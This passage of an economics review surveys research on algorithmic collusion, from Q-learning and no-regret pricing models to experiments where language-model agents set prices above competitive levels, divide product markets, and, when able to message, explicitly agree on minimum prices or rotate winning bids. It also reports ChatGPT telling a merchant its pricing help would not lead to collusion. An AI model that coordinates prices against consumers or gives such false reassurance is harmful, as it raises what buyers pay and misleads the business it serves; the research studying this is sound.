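Asker, Fershtman and Pakes tested the condition of equal learning rates in a pricing market before Banchio and Mantegazza proved it. Two firms sell the same product at a unit cost of 2, choose among 100 prices between 0.01 and 10, and the cheaper firm makes the sale. Because the prices come in steps, there are two competitive outcomes, at about 2.03 and 2.13. The algorithms give no weight to future profit, so no threat could influence them. Prices were competitive when the algorithms updated their estimates for every price in each period, but close to the monopoly level when they updated only the estimate for the price they had charged.

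Banchio and Mantegazza explain the difference with a smaller example with two prices, 0.50 and 2.00. Each firm earns 1.00 if both charge the high price and 0.625 if both charge the low one. A firm that undercuts earns 1.25, and its rival earns nothing.

Suppose both firms charge 2.00 and both estimate that the low price, 0.50, is worth less than 1.00. If each firm updates only its estimate for the price it charges and does not explore, both will charge 2.00 forever. If each updates its estimates for both prices, it calculates that undercutting would have earned 1.25, and both soon switch to 0.50. Each then calculates every period that 2.00 would have earned nothing, so its estimate for 2.00 falls to zero and neither firm goes back.

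A firm needs to know its rival's price and its customers' demand to make this calculation, but partial knowledge may be enough to change prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022), by the same three economists, reports that building some simple economic reasoning into the algorithms that update one price at a time changed prices significantly.

In an auction, the organizer can supply the missing information. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated two bidders who each value an item at 1 and choose among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95. The bidders are buyers, so coordination means keeping bids low. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, and in a second-price auction it pays the loser's bid. In this setup, the competitive outcome under either format is that both bidders bid 0.95.

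The bidders used Q-learning without memory, and the researchers ran 1,000 experiments of a million auctions each. The second-price auctions brought in an average of 0.95 per item, as theory predicts, while the first-price auctions brought in 0.24. The pattern was the same when the bidders kept exploring at a constant rate for 100 million auctions, so they did not bid low just because they had stopped experimenting.

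Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several explanations for the gap and found evidence against three. The first was that second-price auctions are simpler because bidding high is a dominant strategy. Blending the two formats removes the dominant strategy, but bidders still bid competitively when the blend was close to a second-price auction. The second was that profitable higher bids are harder to find in a first-price auction, but letting bidders try only neighboring bids made little difference. The third was that bidders in second-price auctions never discover the low bids, but bidders who started at 0.40 went back to 0.95 when they explored enough.

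The explanation that fits best is that a first-price bidder who wins by a wide margin is overpaying and soon learns to bid just above its rival. In a second-price auction, the winner has no reason to lower its bid because the bid doesn't affect what it pays. After a round of experimentation, first-price bidders therefore tend to converge again on a low bid. Artificially biasing the algorithms' exploration toward low bids produced bids below the competitive level in both formats.

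The researchers then told the first-price bidders after each auction what bid would have won, and had the algorithms use this to update their estimates for every possible bid. Bids rose close to the competitive level. Suppose both bidders move from 0.30 to 0.40. Without the information, each still has a high estimate for 0.30 from when that bid won half the auctions, so they drift back to it. With the information, each updates its estimate for 0.30 after every auction to reflect that the bid would have lost. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it moved its Ad Manager auctions from second-price to first-price.

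Publishing the bids to prevent coordination would be risky against bidders who rely on threats, because it would also help them catch anyone who stops coordinating. An auctioneer who wants to prevent coordination therefore has to know something about the bidders' software.

### High prices when both sellers optimize well

In most of these examples, at least one algorithm fails to find a price or bid that would earn it more. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that correcting this flaw with better software might not solve the problem.

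In the main model, two sellers with no production costs offer the same product, and a single buyer takes the cheaper offer. Prices run in equal steps up to 1, the monopoly price. The competitive price is at most two steps above zero. One seller, the learner, deploys a no-regret algorithm. The other, the optimizer, then chooses a pricing strategy that earns well against that algorithm.

External regret is the shortfall from the best single price, the same quantity that Exp3 keeps low. Over T periods it is

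R(T) = maxₚ Σₜ u(p, qₜ) − Σₜ u(pₜ, qₜ)

where pₜ and qₜ are the learner's and the optimizer's prices in period t, and u is the learner's profit. An algorithm is no-regret if R(T)/T shrinks toward zero as T grows, whatever prices the rival charges. This is a standard property for a learning algorithm to have, and it sounds like a guarantee of sensible pricing.

Suppose the optimizer ignores the learner and draws a price at random from the whole list each period. If the learner charges p, its chance of being cheaper is about 1 − p, so it earns about p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.50. As a no-regret algorithm, the learner must charge close to 0.50 in nearly every period, or its regret would keep growing. It then earns about 0.25 per period. The optimizer makes the sale whenever it draws a price below 0.50, and earns about 0.125 per period. The buyer pays 0.375 on average, although the competitive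 price is close to zero.

An optimizer that tries to maximize its profit should do at least this well, and the learner then profits too. If the optimizer earns an average of c per period, it must charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of the periods. By charging c/2 every time, the learner could have earned at least c²/8 per period, even if the two split the sale when their prices tied. Since the learner has almost no regret, it must have earned nearly that much.

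These guarantees are weak, because c²/8 is only about 0.002 when c is 0.125. In numerical calculations, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found much higher prices. If the optimizer uses the best fixed distribution of prices, the buyer pays about 74 percent of the monopoly price on average, and the sellers share the profit about equally. With 100 possible prices, this distribution makes the learner's profit about the same at every price from 0.36 to 0.98. A little extra probability on 0.99 makes 0.98 the learner's best choice, so the learner charges 0.98 and sells only when the optimizer draws a higher price.

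A ban on threats would not affect either seller, because the optimizer never reacts to anything and the learner changes its price only to earn more. A stricter rule against reacting to competitors would make matters worse, since the optimizer already complies and the learner would no longer be free to compete.

If the optimizer cut its price, the learner would cut its own, because a lower price would then be its most profitable choice. The optimizer therefore avoids low prices, much as it would if threatened. But the learner's response is how a competitor ought to behave, and a regulator could not forbid it without forbidding competition.

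Neither seller necessarily has a reason to change its software, either. Suppose the learner also has no *swap* regret, meaning it could not have earned noticeably more by replacing every use of one price with some other price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that a fixed distribution is then essentially the optimizer's best reply among all possible algorithms, and that the learner is also replying as well as it can. This partly explains why a firm would use software that leads to high prices, as den Boer and colleagues asked, but only in a market with two sellers and a fixed amount of demand.

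In this model, high prices depend on the sellers using different kinds of software. If both use common no-regret algorithms that rarely charge a price with a clearly worse record than another, prices become competitive. The same happens if neither seller has swap regret, also called calibrated regret. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) therefore argues in response that an audit for calibrated regret would catch the optimizer. The audit would have to cover both sellers, since the learner would pass.

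### Punishment and biased learning in simulated trading

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports both learned punishment and biased learning in the same simulated securities market. Several speculators in this market have private information about what a security is worth. When they trade on it, they move the price toward the true value and leave less profit for one another, so they would earn more together if each traded less. Reinforcement-learning algorithms played the speculators and reached profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication.

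How the algorithms coordinated depended mainly on noise, meaning random trading by investors with no information. When there was little noise, and enough other investors whose trades did not respond to information, the algorithms learned price-trigger strategies. A speculator using such a strategy trades cautiously until the price moves in a way that suggests someone has traded too much, then trades aggressively for a while. It doesn't need to see the other speculators' orders, because the price reflects them.

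When prices are very noisy, the algorithms can infer little from them about what the others did, and triggers stop working. Profits stayed high for another reason, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. An algorithm that gets a bad result by chance may drop that way of trading and rarely try it again, which leaves the mistake uncorrected. A lucky result does less lasting damage, because the algorithm repeats the trade and soon finds out what it is worth. Random price movements affect large orders most, so the algorithms are especially likely to drop aggressive trading. Goldstein (2026), in slides for a European Central Bank forum, labels the trigger mechanism "artificial intelligence" and over-pruning "artificial stupidity".

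Noise therefore has opposite effects in different markets. It restored competition between Hansen and colleagues' sellers, probably because it made their experiments less correlated while a bonus in their software kept making them retry neglected prices. A run of bad luck can make a trading algorithm without such a bonus abandon a good strategy. In the trading simulations, both mechanisms harm other investors, who face a less liquid market and less informative prices.

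Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the paper's use of the word "collusion." Brown argues that the word means a secret agreement and suggests wrongdoing, and that the paper's abstract rules out both agreement and intent. The same dispute over definitions divides the research on pricing. It doesn't affect the finding that the speculators earn more than they would under competition.

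The algorithms in that study react to the market but do not plan ahead. In a follow-up that Dou presented in March 2026, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, the traders also anticipate how their actions will affect later events. Goldstein reports that these traders learn to coordinate on whole price paths. They buy aggressively together, creating a bubble, and then sell together, causing a crash-like reversal. Prices become more volatile, and in his paper for the same forum Goldstein describes the behavior as price manipulation.

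## Experiments with language-model agents told only to earn profit

The learning algorithms described so far start with no information about markets, and many need hundreds of thousands of periods to settle on a price. A large language model already has information from its training text, and a firm can deploy it with a page of written instructions. Researchers use such a model as a pricing agent by repeatedly asking it for a price, each time with the same instructions and an updated record of past results. Fish and colleagues began running such experiments in December 2023, and the latest version of their paper adds data from February 2026.

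### What each agent reads and writes

Fish and colleagues used the two-firm logit market from Calvano and colleagues' simulations, with two changes to suit a language model. They multiplied quantities by 100 because "80.4 units" seemed more natural for the model to interpret than "0.804 units". They also multiplied all prices by 1, 3.2 or 10, with a third of the runs at each scale, in case the model reacts to the size of the numbers. The figures below are given without the price scaling.

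In every period, each agent receives one message containing the goal, the cost of producing a unit and a price above which no customer would buy. The message also lists the firm's own price, sales and profit and the rival's price for each of the last 100 periods. The agent does not see the demand formula and is not told that its rival is a computer program, let alone the same model. The two agents cannot send each other messages.

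A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the agents keep notes. Before setting a price, each agent writes down its observations and rewrites two short files, one for plans and one for insights, which it receives in the next period's message. In a market with a single seller, all 12 agents that kept their notes settled on the monopoly price, but only 6 of 12 did when the researchers erased both files after every period.

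The researchers also used the single-seller market to choose a model, because an agent that can't find the best price when it is the only seller is unlikely to reveal much about competition. GPT-4 reached the monopoly price in all three of its runs, while the other four models they tried never reached it.

### Two wordings of the same goal

In the main experiment, the prompt told every agent that its top priority was to maximize the user's long-run profit and that it should explore many pricing strategies. The rest of the prompt's opening paragraph came in two versions. The profit version repeated the goal, telling the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting version encouraged "possibly risky or aggressive options" for gathering data and added that pricing below the competitor usually means more sales. Neither version mentioned collusion, retaliation or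 price wars.

Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets of 300 periods with each wording, using GPT-4 for both firms, in December 2023 and January 2024. They averaged prices and profits over the last 50 periods.

| Agents | Average price | Profit per firm | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4, undercutting wording | 1.69 | 28.6 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, undercutting wording with discounting | 1.69 | 28.3 | 0.52 |
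| GPT-5.2, profit wording | 1.79 | 27.2 | 0.43 |
| Joint monopoly | 1.92 | 33.8 | 1 |

*Prices and profits from Fish and colleagues; Δ calculated from them.*

GPT-4 charged an average of 1.69 with the undercutting wording. Changing a few lines of the prompt to the profit wording raised its prices considerably, in some runs above the monopoly price, and combined profits came close to the monopoly level. Both wordings led to supracompetitive prices within 300 periods, whereas Q-learning needed hundreds of thousands.

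The undercutting wording includes a fact about demand that the profit wording omits. Asker and colleagues found that such facts can matter for simpler algorithms, but this one does not seem to be the cause here. The researchers gave each wording to new agents that had seen no market data and asked whether a firm that prices below a competitor typically sells more. In both groups, all 20 answers were yes.

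In 21 further runs, one firm used the profit wording and the other the undercutting wording. Both still charged more than the competitive price, but the firm with the undercutting wording earned more. The firm with the profit wording charged less than it had against a rival with the same wording, so it adapted to its opponent at least somewhat. Prices stayed high when demand varied at random and when one firm's product was better than the other's.

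The wording of the instructions also mattered in auctions. Two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item in a first-price auction. Each earned an average of 11.5 percent of the item's value when told that lower bids mean lower payments, but only 0.6 percent when told that higher bids win more often. After every auction, the agents learned what bid would have won. That information restored competition among Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learning bidders, but not among the language-model agents told that lower bids mean lower payments.

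### Newer and cheaper models

Because GPT-4 is now an old model, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit wording with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. The average price across 21 runs was 1.79, but the firms coordinated less well than this average suggests. If both had charged 1.79 throughout, each would have earned about 32.5. They earned 27.2, so prices must have varied a good deal between firms, periods or runs. The newer model also earned less with the profit wording than GPT-4 had with the undercutting wording. Supracompetitive pricing therefore still occurs after two years of progress in language models, but it was no stronger in this test.

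Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the main experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, keeping the instructions and note files unchanged. The profit wording again produced significantly higher prices and profits than the undercutting wording. With the profit wording, 76 percent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 percent ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting wording, the average price was below the competitive benchmark. The experiment therefore replicated the effect of wording in a second developer's model, but not the finding that both wordings lead to high prices.

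Automatically searching for better instructions can make coordination more reliable. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), agents with hand-written instructions set unstable prices, and tacit collusion appeared only in the aggregate. Optimized instructions made prices stable, divided profits more evenly, and kept working in new market configurations. They included keeping relative discounts steady and avoiding ties. A firm that lets software tune its agents' instructions could therefore end up using instructions that no person wrote and that lead the agents to coordinate.

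### Putting a plan into an agent's notes

Researchers can use the agents' notes to study why prices are high, which they can't do with Q-learning agents because those don't write notes. Fish and colleagues split the plans from the 42 main runs into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. By a measure of similarity in meaning, 221 of those were closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and about 60 percent of the 221 came from agents given the profit wording.

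However, an agent's written reason may not be what produced its price. To test whether such plans affect behavior, the researchers used a method they call implantation. They reset a finished run to an earlier period, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights and asked it for a price again. They then compared the new price with the agent's original price for that period. They did this with three sentences, in all 42 runs, for both agents and for each period from 2 to 13, which gives 3 × 42 × 2 × 12 = 3,024 observations.

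Prices rose by an average of 0.039. Fish and colleagues report this as about 5 percent of the monopoly markup, the gap between the monopoly price and cost, although 0.039 out of 0.92 is closer to 4 percent. The increase was 0.058 for agents with the undercutting wording and 0.020 for those with the profit wording. The researchers infer that the profit wording already inclines agents to avoid price wars, even when their plans don't mention price wars, so the implanted sentence has less effect.

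Erasing the insights is unlikely to have raised prices by itself. In a companion test, the researchers erased the insights again and implanted four sentences about undercutting in the same way, and prices fell by an average of 0.038 over 4,032 observations. The plan's content therefore affects the price.

The test does not by itself show that concern about price wars kept prices high in the original runs. It measures a single period near the start of a run, when the agent has at most 12 periods of history to weigh against the plan in its notes. In the original runs, fewer than 3 plan sentences in 1,000 mentioned a price war. Fish and colleagues claim only that the agents keep prices up "in part" because of such concerns, and the evidence supports that claim.

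### How strongly the agents retaliate

Fear of a price war is well founded only if rivals do respond to price cuts. Fish and colleagues looked for a response in the prices from periods 101 to 300, by estimating the equation

pᵢ(t) = k + a·pᵢ(t − 1) + b·pⱼ(t − 1) + error

where pᵢ is an agent's own price, pⱼ is its rival's and k is a constant for each firm in each run. The coefficient b measures how closely an agent follows its rival's last price, and a measures how slowly its own price changes. With the profit wording, a was 0.48 and b was 0.10. With the undercutting wording, a was 0.28 and b was 0.02, barely distinguishable from zero.

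The agents' pricing fits a reward-punishment strategy. They lowered their prices after a rival cut its price and raised them after a rival raised its price, and this response faded over several periods. The response was stronger with the prompt wording that produced higher prices.

But the response is too small to make undercutting unprofitable. Suppose both firms charge 1.92 and one cuts its price to 1.66 for a single period. According to the demand formula, the cut raises that firm's profit by about 7.4. A rival with the profit wording, responding at the average rate, lowers its price by less than 0.03 in the next period and by about half as much in the period after. The firm that cut its price loses only about 2.6 in total over all later periods. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, the rival's price fell by about 0.24 after a forced cut, and the firm that made the cut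 lost money.

The equation may understate how harshly the agents would respond to a large, sudden price cut, because it averages over the price changes they happened to make. Forcing one agent to undercut, as Calvano and colleagues did, would test this more directly. On current evidence, GPT-4's prices are algorithmic collusion under the broad 2024 definition. The evidence suggests, but does not establish, that they also meet Harrington's earlier definition, which requires punishment.

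### Dividing two products between two firms

Firms can also avoid competing by staying out of each other's markets. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, studied two firms that each decided how much to produce of two products, A and B. Each product's price was 100 minus half the total quantity of it that the two firms supplied. In the main setup, one firm made A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and the other had the opposite costs. Both firms were run by copies of the same model. The agents kept notes and saw the last 15 rounds, but they could not exchange messages and did not know that the game would end after 50 rounds.

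If each firm maximizes its own profit one round at a time, both products sell for about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If each firm instead makes only the product that costs it less and prices it as a monopolist would, both prices rise to 70 and each firm's profit rises to 1,800. Under this division, consumer surplus, the difference between what customers were willing to pay and what they do pay, falls to about 67 percent of its competitive level.

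In the run that Lin and colleagues present as typical of GPT-4.1, the firms divided the products completely, and consumer surplus fell to about 73 percent of the competitive level. Lin and colleagues also tested five other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Many of the models divided the products effectively, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt consumers.

Lin and colleagues report that agents stayed out of a product once they had left it, although returning would have raised their short-run profit. In the fully divided market, a firm could add about 200 to its profit of 1,800 by making 20 units of its rival's product, if the rival did not respond. They interpret this restraint as an implicit understanding that the rival would retaliate. One GPT-4.1 agent did warn of "sudden retaliation" in its notes. But a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent wrote that its rival's cutback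 had created a chance to return, and that complete specialization might not be best in the long term.

A simpler explanation is that the instructions told agents that producing little or none of a product may be justified if it raises profit, "especially when marginal costs are high". In the main setup, each firm had one high-cost product, so this sentence nearly describes the outcome. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 agents also divided the products when the costs were 49 and 50. The instructions also urged agents to keep testing changes of 15 to 20 units in either direction, which should have led some of them to resume making the other product.

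### When the agents can talk

In all these experiments, the agents had only past market results to go by. If agents can send each other messages, they can reach an agreement, and their coordination becomes explicit collusion.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each had the goal of maximizing its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

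Anthropic reports that the agents still colluded when it removed all direct communication, matching one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Matching prices are weak evidence of collusion, because sellers with the same costs and similar products would also charge the same price under competition, only a lower one. The account does not compare the agents' prices with a competitive benchmark. Anthropic also reports that copies of one model tend to make the same choices, which is another reason to expect identical prices. In a programming exercise, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name.

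*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more detailed record of what agents say. Three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded for eight rounds in a simulated auction. The price of each trade was halfway between the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price. The agents had instructions to maximize their total profit. They could send messages or stay silent, and the instructions included no suggestions about what to say.

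Sellers running on each of the 13 models tested proposed minimum asking prices or took turns at the best trades. A Grok 4 agent wrote, "Let's rotate who gets the high bid". OpenAI's o3 model read the records and scored each game for illegality from 0 to 10. The share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 19 percent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 percent for Grok 4.

These percentages are rough. A single model, which was also one of the models under test, did the scoring, and it judged what the agents wrote rather than how far prices rose above a competitive level. Some of the high scores are debatable. When sellers could not write to one another, a Claude Opus 4 seller arranged with a buyer to ask 40 against a bid of 64, so that they would trade at 52. The judge gave this 9 out of 10, but agreeing on a price with a customer is normally bargaining. The proposals among sellers are much clearer,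 because those agents wrote out price-fixing schemes in plain language without being told to coordinate.

Other experiments suggest that communication strengthens coordination. Neves and Bussmann (2026), in *Smart Agent Based Modelling with LLMs*, found supracompetitive prices in a two-firm market without any instruction to collude, and report that communication amplified the agents' behavior, which included imitating concern about collusion. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models used the available channels to collude. But in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

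Agents that fix prices by message leave investigators a record of the agreement, but if the agents only watch each other's prices, investigators have just the prices and, if the firm stores them, the agents' notes.

### Strategy, textbook knowledge or wording

The high prices that agents set without exchanging messages have at least three possible explanations. The agents may predict how their rivals would react and set prices accordingly. They may repeat advice from their training text, which presumably includes much writing about the dangers of price wars. Or the wording of the task may lead them to set high prices in any market.

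An agent that reasons strategically should respond to its rival and to how much the future matters, and rewording the same goal should make little difference. GPT-4 charged less against a rival with the undercutting wording, and its plans influenced its prices. Much of the other evidence is hard to square with strategic reasoning. Prices differed widely between the profit and undercutting wordings, although both describe the same market and goal. Some agents charged more than the monopoly price, which is too high even for two firms that coordinate perfectly. The retaliation that Fish and colleagues measured was too mild to make undercutting unprofitable.

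Fish and colleagues' test of discounting shows less than it seems to. They changed the undercutting wording to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, and average prices over 12 runs hardly moved. But that preference holds for any firm with a discount factor below 1, including one that values the next period's profit at 99 percent of today's. High prices in this market can last at any discount factor above about 0.4, so a strategic agent had no clear reason to cut its price. The agents' written plans are more informative. They were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars as plans written with the original undercutting wording, although the new sentence made the future less important. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future at all made the model focus on it.

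That looks more like association than calculation, which supports the textbook-knowledge explanation. If agents learned the advice in training, they should voice it before they have any evidence about their rivals, and Anthropic's agent did so in the first round. The language of the instructions might also matter, since training text differs between languages, and Neves and Bussmann found that outcomes changed between English and Portuguese. However, Lin and colleagues chose a two-product market partly because published texts seldom discuss it, and their agents still divided it. DeepSeek-V3.1 was presumably trained on many of the same books as GPT-4, yet it set much lower prices when given the same instructions. Nobody can yet trace a model's pricing to particular documents in its training data.

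Telling the agents that the next period is the last would help show why they avoid price cuts. An agent deterred by expected retaliation should then undercut, while one that repeats general advice about price wars probably would not.

The wording of the instructions has the most direct support as an explanation, because researchers varied it while holding the market constant. Changing it altered GPT-4's prices, DeepSeek's prices and the bids in auctions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a simple instruction to avoid collusion lowered prices to between 1.03 and 1.05, close to cost and below the level at which each firm would do best on its own. Neither strategic reasoning about profit nor textbook pricing advice would produce prices that low. Wording does not explain everything, since GPT-4 still reached a Δ of 0.55 with instructions that drew attention to undercutting.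 Most plausibly, models start with different inclinations toward high or low prices, which the instructions strengthen or weaken.

A business would find this hard to detect in advance, because both of Fish and colleagues' prompts look like ordinary requests for pricing help. A merchant who asks the model about the risk may also get false reassurance. When the researchers asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether its pricing help would lead them to collude with other sellers, its answer was no.

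## When the agents share a model and when they differ

Most of the experiments so far gave every firm in a market the same software. Den Boer and colleagues objected that Q-learning firms would need an agreement to be so closely synchronized. The objection is weaker for language models, because only a few companies supply the leading ones and competitors can end up with the same model just by buying popular products. Competitors can also end up with different models, and it isn't obvious how that would affect prices. Firms that share a model may settle on a common price more easily, but a mixed market could contain one model that raises prices and others that follow.

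### Four models in eleven combinations

In October 2026, Lee compared agents that shared a model with agents that used different ones, in the four-firm market with a competitive price of 1.33 and a joint-monopoly price of 2.05. The agents ran on the cheapest tier of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano, with the lowest reasoning setting. Larger models that reason at length may behave differently. Lee gave the agents a shortened form of Fish and colleagues' profit wording, and the agents could not communicate.

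Four of the 11 market compositions used a single model, six had two firms on each of two models, and one had one firm on each of the four models. Lee ran each composition 20 times, with 200 periods per run.

| Models in the market | Average price | Average Δ | Average Δ of the same models on their own | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | – | 19 |
| Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | – | 19 |
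| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | – | 14 |
| GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | – | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 |
| All four | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 |

*Results from Lee for the last 50 periods. A run settled if prices changed in at most five of those periods.*

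The negative Δ in the GPT markets is not evidence that the firms competed, because in 14 of the 20 runs prices drifted to between 2.80 and 3.20, far above the monopoly level. The agents' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to rivals, so prices followed whichever firm had moved last. In four of the Gemini runs, prices were similarly high because all the firms stayed at their opening price of 3.00. At that price, the demand formula implies that about 93 percent of customers buy nothing and each firm earns less than half of its competitive profit. The agents nevertheless called this a stable cooperative equilibrium.

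DeepSeek's average combines two different outcomes. Half of its runs ended near the competitive price after a series of one-cent undercuts, and the other half settled at prices between 1.60 and 2.20.

Mixing models did not reliably lower Δ. It averaged 0.31 across mixed markets and 0.40 across same-model markets, a difference that chance could easily explain. Pairing Gemini with Claude or DeepSeek raised Δ above the average for the two models on their own, while pairing Claude with DeepSeek or GPT brought Δ below it.

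Lee traces this pattern to the models' opening prices and to when they stop changing them. Every Gemini firm opened at 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which Gemini and Claude firms almost stopped changing them, so the market stayed about where it was. A market with two Gemini firms starts at higher prices, and tends to end at higher prices, than one with Claude and DeepSeek, where DeepSeek pushes prices down further by answering almost two thirds of new undercuts in the early periods with a cut of its own. A single Gemini firm among four different models could not keep prices high, and half of those runs ended near the competitive level.

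The evidence for individual combinations is weak. After a correction for testing seven mixtures, only the drop in the four-model market remains statistically significant, and only on one of Lee's two tests. GPT's effect on stability is much clearer. Only 11 of the 100 runs with a GPT firm settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without one.

### Why the price leader earns less

In markets with both Gemini and DeepSeek firms, the Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek firms 1.79. At those prices, the demand formula gives each Gemini firm about 20 percent of the customers and a profit of 0.167. Each DeepSeek firm gets 25 percent and earns 0.197. The DeepSeek firms did far better here than in markets with only DeepSeek firms, because the Gemini firms kept prices high and the DeepSeek firms charged slightly less.

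A Gemini firm could end this by matching the lower price, but after period 30, Gemini firms lowered their price in the period after a rival undercut them only 22 percent of the time. Claude firms did so only 18 percent of the time. Economists have long described the same pattern among human-run firms, where the price leader loses customers to followers that charge a little less.

Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. When all four models competed, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek, and Gemini again earned the least of the three. Lee points out that a regulator looking for the firm that led prices up would therefore find the one that gained least from the increase.

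The weak reactions also make it doubtful that this is collusion in Harrington's sense. The high prices lasted mostly because the agents had stopped adjusting, not because rivals punished price cuts.

### Differences in goals, data and method

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li, Tsoukalas and Yuan varied the firms' goals and the information available to them. They used the same demand formula, and most of their agents ran on a downloadable DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The instructions set δ at 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for impatient ones. The researchers ran each condition 10 times, for up to 1,000 periods per run.

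| Agents | Average price | Competitive price | Price above competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| Two impatient | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 1.47 | 10% |
| One sees its rival's prices, one does not | 1.58 | 1.47 | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 1.47 | 2% |
| One language model, one Q-learner that is still learning | 1.58 | 1.47 | 8% |
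| One larger model, one smaller | 1.78 | 1.47 | 21% |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

*Average prices from Keppo and colleagues. Own calculation of the competitive prices for three and five firms, and of the percentages for three or more.*

For three, four and five agents, the paper reports increases of 36, 11 and 3 percent, but it measures all of them from the competitive price for two firms. More firms mean a lower competitive price, so these figures understate the effect. The three agents charged 2.00, which is exactly the joint-monopoly price for three firms. Coordination did weaken with a fourth and fifth agent, and the five never settled. But even with five, prices did not return to the competitive level. (In the conditions that never settled, the average uses only the lowest price in the final period,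 so those figures are probably low too.)

The effect of unequal data fits the theory of retaliation. A firm that can't see its rival's prices can't reliably tell when the rival has undercut it. If rivals detect a price cut only with probability d, the critical discount factor becomes

δ ≥ (πᴰ − πᴹ) / [(πᴰ − πᴹ) + d(πᴹ − πᴺ)]

In the earlier four-firm example, the threshold is 0.56 when rivals notice every price cut and 0.72 when they notice half of cuts. In a typical run with unequal data, the agent that could see both prices settled at 1.55, just below its rival's 1.60, and the rival never responded.

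When one agent was patient and the other impatient, prices were 10 percent above the competitive level, even though an impatient agent has no reason to fear punishment. Part of this increase doesn't depend on any threat. In a typical run, the patient agent charged about 1.65, and an impatient agent's most profitable reply to that is about 1.55, which is still above the competitive price.

Keppo and colleagues say prices were low against Q-learners because the Q-learners couldn't interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate. A simpler explanation is that the Q-learners had too little time to adapt. The researchers had trained each one with another Q-learner, and Calvano and colleagues' algorithms also lost most of their coordination when they were first paired with a new partner. Q-learning is so slow that 1,000 periods are too few to show whether a mixed pair would eventually coordinate.

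### Telling the agents not to collude

The researchers repeated the main conditions with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, five times each. Two patient agents charged 2.31, and a patient agent and an impatient one averaged 2.00. The researchers count this as further evidence that unequal patience weakens collusion. But both prices are above the two-firm monopoly price of 1.92. If both firms charged the average, Δ would be about 0.14 for the patient pair and 0.96 for the unequal one. The difference in patience lowered prices but probably brought the firms closer to the joint-monopoly profit.

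These were also the agents whose prices fell almost to cost when the researchers told them to avoid collusion. Each firm in the patient pair then earned about a tenth of its competitive profit, so few businesses would keep that instruction voluntarily. The agents with unequal data were an exception and charged 1.44, close to the competitive price.

A written ban did much less in the two-product market that Lin and colleagues studied. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) scored each run from 0 to 4 by how much more the firms specialized, and how much more concentrated each product's market became, than under competition. The average score was 3.10 without a ban and 3.02 with one. With GPT-5 mini, the model whose prices had fallen almost to cost in the other study, the score was 2.93 without a ban and 3.60 with one. One possible reason is that an agent setting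 a single price can obviously obey by charging less, whereas making mostly the product that costs its firm less to produce may look merely efficient, even to the agent itself.

### What kind of difference matters

Keppo and colleagues call coordination fragile when agents differ, while Lee finds that mixing models does not in itself reduce it. The two studies mostly varied different things. Lee gave every firm the same goal, instructions and data, and changed only the model. In Keppo and colleagues' study, the largest drops in coordination came from changing an agent's goal, its data or its entire method of learning. The studies agree where they overlap. Pairing a larger language model with a smaller one barely changed the price, although the agents took more than twice as long to settle.

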